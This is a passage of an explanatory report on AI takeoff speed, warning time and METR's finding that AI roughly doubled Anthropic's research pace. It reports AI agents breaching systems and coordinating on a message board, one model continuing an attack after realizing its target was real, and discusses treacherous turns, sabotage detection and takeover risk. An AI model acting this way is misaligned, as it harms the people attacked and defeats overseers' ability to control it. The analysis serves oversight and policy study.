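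Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake and took the real world for a test. Anthropic had incorrectly told them that they had no internet access. One model took the 2026 date on the computers' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. A second kept attacking after it realized that its target was real, while a third, the newest, stopped when it realized this. Anthropic regards the difference as a hopeful sign but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. An AI that often mistakes the real world for a test could do harm without meaning to, even if it behaves well when it knows the stakes are real.

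### Delays at different takeoff speeds

In the earlier worked example, the warning period was four years at the ordinary pace of AI progress, and the response took six months. The actual delays in 2026 were shorter than six months. The next table shows how fast progress would have to be for each delay to use up the whole warning period.

| Delay | Length | Fastest pace that leaves enough time |
|---|---|---|
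| Start of the Hugging Face attack to the halt of the main model | 14 days | about 100 times the ordinary pace |
| First sign of the message board to the same halt | 60 days | about 24 times |
| Medicare breach to closure of the portal | 89 days | about 16 times |
| First Claude breach to the halt of Anthropic's tests | at least 84 days | at most about 17 times |

In a soft takeoff at the ordinary pace, a delay of 84 days would use up about 6 percent of the warning time. At ten times that pace it would use up 57 percent, and at 50 times it would be nearly three times as long as the warning time. A takeoff lasting hours or a few days would be over before OpenAI had connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

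People would probably respond more slowly in a takeoff than they did in these cases, because these responses were easy. OpenAI gave up a prototype that it hadn't planned to sell, and Australia closed a website of statistics. Nobody had to persuade a rival company to stop, or switch off a system that hospitals and banks relied on. Even six months could be too short for either.

However, the delays might shrink with practice. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI and Anthropic to find several other breaches within weeks. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents that involved its agents, and it is spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records. If companies had routinely done such searches, they would have found the April and June breaches much sooner.

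The number of days before anyone reacts is also a misleading measure of how much AI agents can do in that time. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined it and sent over a thousand messages. If agents become faster or more numerous, they will be able to do far more in the same number of days.

### Incidents missing from the record

The table includes only breaches that someone noticed, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose people discover half of all breaches after one month and the other half after two years. Anyone who checked after one year would know only about the breaches that took a month to discover, and would conclude that detection takes a month.

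The table also leaves out many incidents that people did notice. Inc. Russia reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 incidents, most of which hadn't been public before. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. The Decoder reports that METR found dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so OpenAI's prominence in the table may partly reflect how much it has disclosed.

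These agents were also far from superhuman at avoiding detection. They crashed the service they depended on, wrote down their plans, and left credentials where investigators could match them. They weren't trying to take over anything larger than their tests, and Anthropic saw no sign in its cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. An AI preparing a treacherous turn would have more reason to hide, so it could go unnoticed for longer than these agents did in 2026.

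Outside researchers may find some of what the companies missed. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives Apollo Research, METR and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for sabotage and attempts to conceal it, but only in models and training periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on in advance.

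## How fast AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

In 2026 METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, looking for signs of a takeoff rather than of an unfriendly AI. It investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI helping with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably the main reason.

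METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes their list of what Anthropic let them see. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, how much code the company and some of its research teams produced, and spending on AI agents. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 key employees, but not about the most sensitive topics. Anthropic refused to share relevant information in a few cases.

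Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring the speedup collected much of the data and commented on the analysis. Their involvement probably prevented misunderstandings, but it left METR relying on the company's own specialists for much of its evidence. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

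### Twice the earlier rate

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So in one year Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate, with a range of 18 months to almost three years across the confidence interval.

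This interval reflects the scatter in the scores but not doubts about whether the index measures the right thing, so METR also gave a broader judgement. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

In the earlier worked example, people had four years of warning at the ordinary pace. They would have about 37 months at 1.3 times that pace, 24 months at twice the pace, and 16 months at three times. Someone who needs six months to respond has enough time in all three cases, so the speedup is worrying mainly because it might continue.

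Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the speedup at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its own figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October.

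Among the public models alone, a single jump could explain much of the rise. Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year, then a company releases a larger kind of model that adds 8 points at once, and the old rate resumes. Scores rise 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. Anthropic introduced a larger kind of model, called Mythos, in 2026. thezvi considers a single jump a reasonable explanation of the public scores, but not of the scores when unreleased models are included.

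LessWrong user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways to see which explanations fit. dprkay suspects a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a moderate acceleration, and finds that the scores fit this well if the later trend is 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. This explanation also implies a faster underlying pace, but a few extra models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

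METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress at messier work. Anthropic's rate from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look impressive. But some growth rates seem to have risen again very recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model can do in practice.

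### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Anthropic trains its models with more computation every year, but it was already doing that before October 2025. More computation would explain the speedup only if computation had started growing faster. METR is confident that computation for training did not.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* considers other possible causes of the speedup. A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or an important discovery could have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026.

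The 80 percent is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the additional 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18. The AI-attributable acceleration, or how many times faster progress is because of AI, is then about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). If AI accounts for only half of the increase, the acceleration is about 1.3. Both figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

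METR reached its estimate largely by ruling out other explanations, so the estimate could be wrong if it missed one. AI progress has sped up before when people found better ways to train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures of progress since 2023 and reports that progress sped up on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR's baseline already includes many months of reasoning models, so they can't simply explain the new speedup too. But another improvement in training methods could raise the pace for a year or so, and outsiders would have trouble telling its effect apart from that of AI's help with research.

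### What employees and code counts add

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them by far more than a factor of 1.6 or 1.9. In informal polls on Slack, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, that was double what employees had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. Both figures can be roughly right, since someone who does half of their work 12 times as fast gets only about 1.8 times as much done overall.

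Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April. It also proposes a way to make such claims precise. If AI makes a company's staff four times as productive, the company should be equally happy to have no AI but employees who do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. According to the post, Anthropic's AI was very unlikely to be worth that much.

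Counting code is a way to estimate the speedup without asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done.

As a simple illustration, suppose coding and all other research work matter equally, and research output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, gives 2.8 times as much research (√8). But if AI writes four lines where a person would have written one, the useful code has only doubled, and research output rises by a factor of 1.4. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with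 his assumptions and conclusion. The code count is better evidence than the polls, but it can't distinguish a factor of 1.4 from one of 2.8 unless the value of the code is also known.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and tell readers when a finding depended on something they weren't allowed to see.

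Readers can therefore examine the AECI scores and argue about the slope, as dprkay did. They can't check much of the case that AI caused the speedup because, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate. They also can't check whether the speedup is likely to continue. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computation or data would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible limits several times as it received more details, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic also removed the analysis others would need to judge METR's conclusion.

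METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to put it together. Thezvi reads the report as suggesting that the hidden evidence is stronger than what METR published. This may be true, since METR's researchers hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and changed their minds after seeing the data. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

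Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster and reveal commercial secrets.

He has a point, since everyone would have less warning time if every developer knew how to speed up their research. But that's a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from people who don't build AI. thezvi recommends that the United States Congress demand the full report, which would let officials check METR's conclusions without giving competitors the details.

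### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic had already decided that a doubling of its pace should count as an early warning. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules that the company writes for itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if two things are true:

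1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computation or other inputs.

By the time Anthropic reaches this point, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development, according to Rodriguez.

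METR had criticized Anthropic's earlier way of watching for such a speedup. In May, METR reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated research. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of this kind, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how employees used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and asked for evidence that would change before that point.

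METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report depended heavily on material outsiders couldn't see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best models had reached the top of its best tests. Those tests can no longer show whether a newer model is much stronger.

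The private version of the report was less definite about the threshold. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

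| Date in 2026 | Where the estimate appeared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significantly faster, but less than twice |
| August | The private version of that report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| September | Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | Documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Early November | Filing for Anthropic's sale of shares | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
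| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

*These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Some describe the speed of research and others the rise in test scores.*

The filing was for Anthropic's initial public offering. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company hadn't judged any current model to be past the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also acknowledged that it hadn't always recognized a significant acceleration promptly, and warned investors that it might not in the future.

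A few days later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside its main assessment. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

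Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and gives only her own opinion.

Whether she is right depends partly on what "plausibly due to AI" means. METR's best guess meets the threshold almost exactly if it's enough that progress has doubled and AI is probably the main cause, but the figure of about 1.6 falls short if AI's contribution has to double the pace by itself. The answer also depends on the fastest earlier rate. dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, the recent rate would be only 1.6 times the fastest earlier one.

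McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

### Whether the threshold gave warning in time

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. METR's judgement that the models of that date had plausibly crossed the threshold became public 113 days later, on 5 November. At twice the ordinary pace, AI would advance in that time by more than it ordinarily does in seven months.

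Some delay is unavoidable because measuring a rate of progress takes several models. If Anthropic's models improved by 29 points a year instead of 15, they would be only a little more than one point ahead of the old trend after a month, and about three and a half points ahead after three months. dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that seemed to be versions of the same trained system, so the first month or so of a doubled pace could be hard to distinguish from such differences.

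A much larger acceleration would be easier to see. At ten times the old rate, the models would be more than 11 points ahead of the old trend after one month. But by then they would have made as much progress as they used to make in ten months, and someone would still have to test them and believe the results.

Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting acceleration that the company *expects*, so it doesn't have to wait for a clear trend. This only works if the company acts on uncertain forecasts. In August its estimate was just below the threshold of two, and it thought two was plausible, but it told the public that the threshold hadn't been met. This wasn't necessarily dishonest, since its central estimate was below the threshold. But waiting for confirmation before giving a warning leaves less time to act on it.

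The warning still came early enough by the standards of the worked example, where a doubled pace leaves 24 months. METR also agrees that the July models weren't dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Whether the warning came in time for Anthropic depends on how much progress the company has made on the protections it meant to have ready. A company preparing to sell shares also has reasons both to exaggerate a speedup and to play it down, because investors may like a rapid speedup but the company's safety rules make it burdensome. Outsiders should therefore decide whether the company has crossed the threshold. The trust that oversees Anthropic had the authority to request an external review of the August report but, according to thezvi, didn't request one.

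### Sixteen-minute tasks

Some of the best evidence against an imminent takeoff is AI's performance in everyday research at other companies. In September, OpenAI published figures on how often its AI succeeded at real internal tasks of different lengths, and it updated them in November. Google released similar figures with its Gemini Argon model. Naam calculates from these figures, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted in AI's favour to account for faulty tools and unclear or impossible tasks.

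Forecasters often extrapolate from METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete. Naam finds that estimates based on those tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap exists because METR measures how long a task would take a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for that would still leave OpenAI's figure at about a third of what the tests suggest. Naam thinks the rest comes from a bias in the tests, because researchers can automatically grade only tasks with clear answers, and real work is messier.

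An AI that succeeds at four out of five tasks can't do much research without someone checking its work along the way. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row, and each success is independent, the AI completes all ten only about 11 percent of the time.

AI could still double the speed of the person who checks its work. Suppose a researcher gives AI a task that takes 16 minutes by hand, spends three minutes checking the result, and redoes the one in five that fail. Each task then takes about six minutes of the researcher's time on average (3 + 0.2 × 16), so this kind of work goes about two and a half times as fast. This fits what Anthropic employees told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and not by working independently. Naam's figures are therefore compatible with a twofold speedup, although they make it harder to believe that AI will soon run whole projects.

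His stronger point is that from June to October, the length of task at which OpenAI's AI succeeded 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict. If that continues, people will limit the pace of research for longer than many forecasts assume. But the figures cover only a few months at one company, and researchers may give AI harder tasks of the same length as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so outsiders can't tell whether its AI does better than OpenAI's on real tasks or whether the company just gets more out of AI that fails as often.

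### More computers and more money

Another objection is that Anthropic may have sped up simply by spending more. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though their analysis doesn't settle how much came from AI. He adds that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with the leading models. A company can improve quickly while catching up, without surpassing the best existing models, because others have already shown what is possible.

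METR's finding about training computation doesn't fully answer this. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee giving his own views on his blog Hyperdimensional, points out that training is only one use of computation. Anthropic also runs AI to write code, design experiments, produce training data and analyse results. Every leading company has greatly increased its spending on these uses since METR's baseline period.

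This objection applies to only some of the conclusions from METR's report. If Anthropic runs ten times as many AI agents and they speed up its research, AI is still causing the speedup, though Anthropic has to pay for the extra agents. Suppose a company has to spend five times as much on running agents to double its pace of research. If the next doubling also takes a fivefold increase, the company will be spending 25 times the original amount for four times the pace, and its budget will soon stop the acceleration. If better models instead let it double its pace again on the same computers, its budget won't stop the acceleration.

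Only the second case could produce an explosion in software alone. METR's result doesn't establish that AI has reached it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit progress at a later stage, although he thinks a doubling of pace rules out the most pessimistic versions of that argument. Reports of how much companies spend on running AI for research would help outsiders tell which case applies. METR saw Anthropic's spending on agents, but the figures aren't public.

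### Weak and strong recursion

Ball also thinks people use "recursive self-improvement" for two very different things. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology is important for making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor, which as far as he knows has never happened.

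He accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress at well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers specify most of these tasks, following goals set by human managers. McCandlish likewise reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

Ball's distinction is more useful for judging who is in control than for judging speed. People who choose the research questions and check the answers have many chances to notice that something is wrong with an AI, and they lose most of those chances if AI develops its successors alone. But Ball expects that weak recursion could make AI capabilities grow faster over the next year than anyone has yet seen. In the worked example, a pace ten times the ordinary one leaves too little time to respond, whether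 or not people still nominally direct the research.

There may also be no clear moment when one kind becomes the other. A company could let AI choose the next experiment, then the next ten, then the aims of a whole project, while managers approve each step with less and less understanding of it. Ball wants laws that keep people in practical control, and he supports placing outside evaluators in the largest companies. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because the companies rely on the same tools for safety research and monitoring their agents.

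Anthropic takes a similar position on strong recursion in its filing. UA.News reports that the company doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. It is considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy that would keep people in control of that work.

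## What forecasters expect of takeoff speed

After METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, several forecasters responded within weeks by moving their dates earlier. Some now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI. But most of the new forecasts are about when a takeoff will start, while warning time depends on how long it lasts.

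### Forecasts of length

Few people have published a forecast of how long a takeoff would last. Davidson's median forecast in 2023 was that it would take three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The Metaculus forecasters who gave Christiano's output test a 69 percent chance were judging a related question, how gradually economic growth would speed up.

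The AI Futures Project forecasts both the dates and the length of takeoff. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence as about one year, and Eli Lifland's as about two. If a takeoff lasts one year and people need six months to respond, they have to act on a sign of unfriendly AI that appears in the first six months. Most of the improvement in AI would probably come in the second half of the year, since progress would be speeding up.

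The group is much less certain about when a takeoff would start. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070.

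The August update also made very fast takeoffs less likely in the group's model, because it added the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Brendan Halstead suspected that the group's model still left out other delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he made AI take at least six months to go from automated coder to the level of top human experts. In most simulations he also capped the length of takeoff at two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips. These adjustments are sensible guesses about what the model omits, but they can't yet be checked against a real takeoff.

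### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited to talk about AI that does AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

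Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Participants also disagreed widely about when an explosion would happen and how quickly, so the interviews don't give a typical length for a takeoff.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some participants thought company researchers were better informed because they had watched the progress themselves. Others pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Academics have their own bias, because talking about an intelligence explosion at a university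 can, according to one participant, get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through contacts and recommendations. Because the sample wasn't random, it can't show how common each view is, but it is useful for learning why researchers disagree.

The interviews also suggest that outsiders might see little of a takeoff. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

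### The AI Futures Project's revisions

In the group's *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated the pace of actual progress relative to each numerical prediction, and the average was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 percent when more data came in by July. In August, the group put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

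A slower pace delays a takeoff and makes it longer. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the one-year takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. After adjusting for this, they got a two-year takeoff, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The group's forecasts then moved the other way:

| Forecast made in 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
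|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Before November | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to new METR data on the length of task that AI can complete. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of this length's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings his date for an automated coder forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3), a third of the total shift. The medians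 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected length of the takeoff hardly changed.

### An extrapolation from coding speed

The August update relies mostly on "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially:

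*months until an automated coder = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]*

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so an automated coder arrives in May 2028. Other plausible inputs give quite different dates:

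| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 8 months | June 2029 |

The uplift of 4 comes from Anthropic's April survey of its staff. The uplift of 1.2 is the upper end of what METR measured in a study, although METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

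The doubling time is the weakest input. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthens this to three and a half months because one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The doubling time would still be right if employees had always exaggerated by the same proportion, but it would be too short if they exaggerated more as enthusiasm for AI grew.

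Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from coding uplift, company revenue and METR's task lengths all gave similar dates. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because he guessed many of the inputs. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured inputs that supported their existing views.

Halstead also raised the possibility that poor alignment in AI could slow the automation of coding. Engineers save little time if they have to check everything an untrustworthy AI does. In that case, visible misbehaviour would delay a takeoff as well as give warning. The delay would disappear if the AI learned to hide its faults or engineers stopped checking.

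### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's report, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, using Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November.

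All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Together, these forecasts leave a substantial chance that both arrive within about a year. The group used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to try | July or September 2027 |
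| Extend what staff say about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's help with research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson that assumes a software explosion | During 2027 |
| Keep only the group's simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

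The February date is the least robust. If the acceleration was really nearer 1.2, as the low end of METR's range would imply, the last method discards the simulations that were right. The date also moves later if the simulations must match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in the typical simulation that reaches 1.7.

The methods also share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's assessment or on what Anthropic reports about itself, so one mistake about Anthropic could shift several dates. The methods' agreement makes 2027 plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

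Thezvi thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50 percent. He also thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when AI companies described their own progress, and that some are now overreacting. This seems a fair reading of METR's report, since the report confirmed much of what the companies had said but left a wide range for the size of the speedup.

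### Christiano's warning

Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now thinks a very rapid one could begin soon. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

Years earlier, he had given a fast takeoff about the same one in three chance, but that forecast had no date. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled world output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 test, because output would not have doubled over a four-year period first.

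*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) attributes his change of mind to AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science and to the evidence from Anthropic and METR. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if machine learning took a similar leap.

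Mathematics is an imperfect guide because a computer can check many proofs with little computation, while a new training method may need a large, slow experiment. Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but replies that it also attracts far more money and attention because the leading companies are trying to automate it.

Christiano said in his Hinton Lectures that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He has no quantitative model for these estimates and calls any such figure a subjective opinion. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

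Christiano also warns about what could happen after people detect a problem. He fears someone would steal a dangerous model, or the method for building it, while its developer was holding it back. The developer would then be racing a rival with the same AI and might feel unable to stop, even if it could see its own models going wrong. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

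### The September paper

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September, had already warned about a takeoff. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They think automation could fit years of progress into months or less, partly because only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, while a company could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers.

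AI pioneers writing in a personal capacity cited "tentative" extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). In one of their scenarios, a year of progress takes weeks. But *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. Shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

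The paper is good evidence that senior people at rival companies take a hard takeoff seriously, but weaker evidence about how likely one is, because it relies heavily on the same Anthropic and OpenAI reports that everyone else uses.

### The sceptics

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, led the chess-program study that estimated *r* to be below 1. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of a software-only explosion within three years. By that he means something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

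The two men agree that this isn't an enormous difference, and that even the lower probability, a one in ten chance of a takeoff that fast, calls for a serious plan. But Erdil's median also leaves a good chance that people have more than a decade, so a plan for dealing with unfriendly AI should also work if the crisis comes later than 2027.

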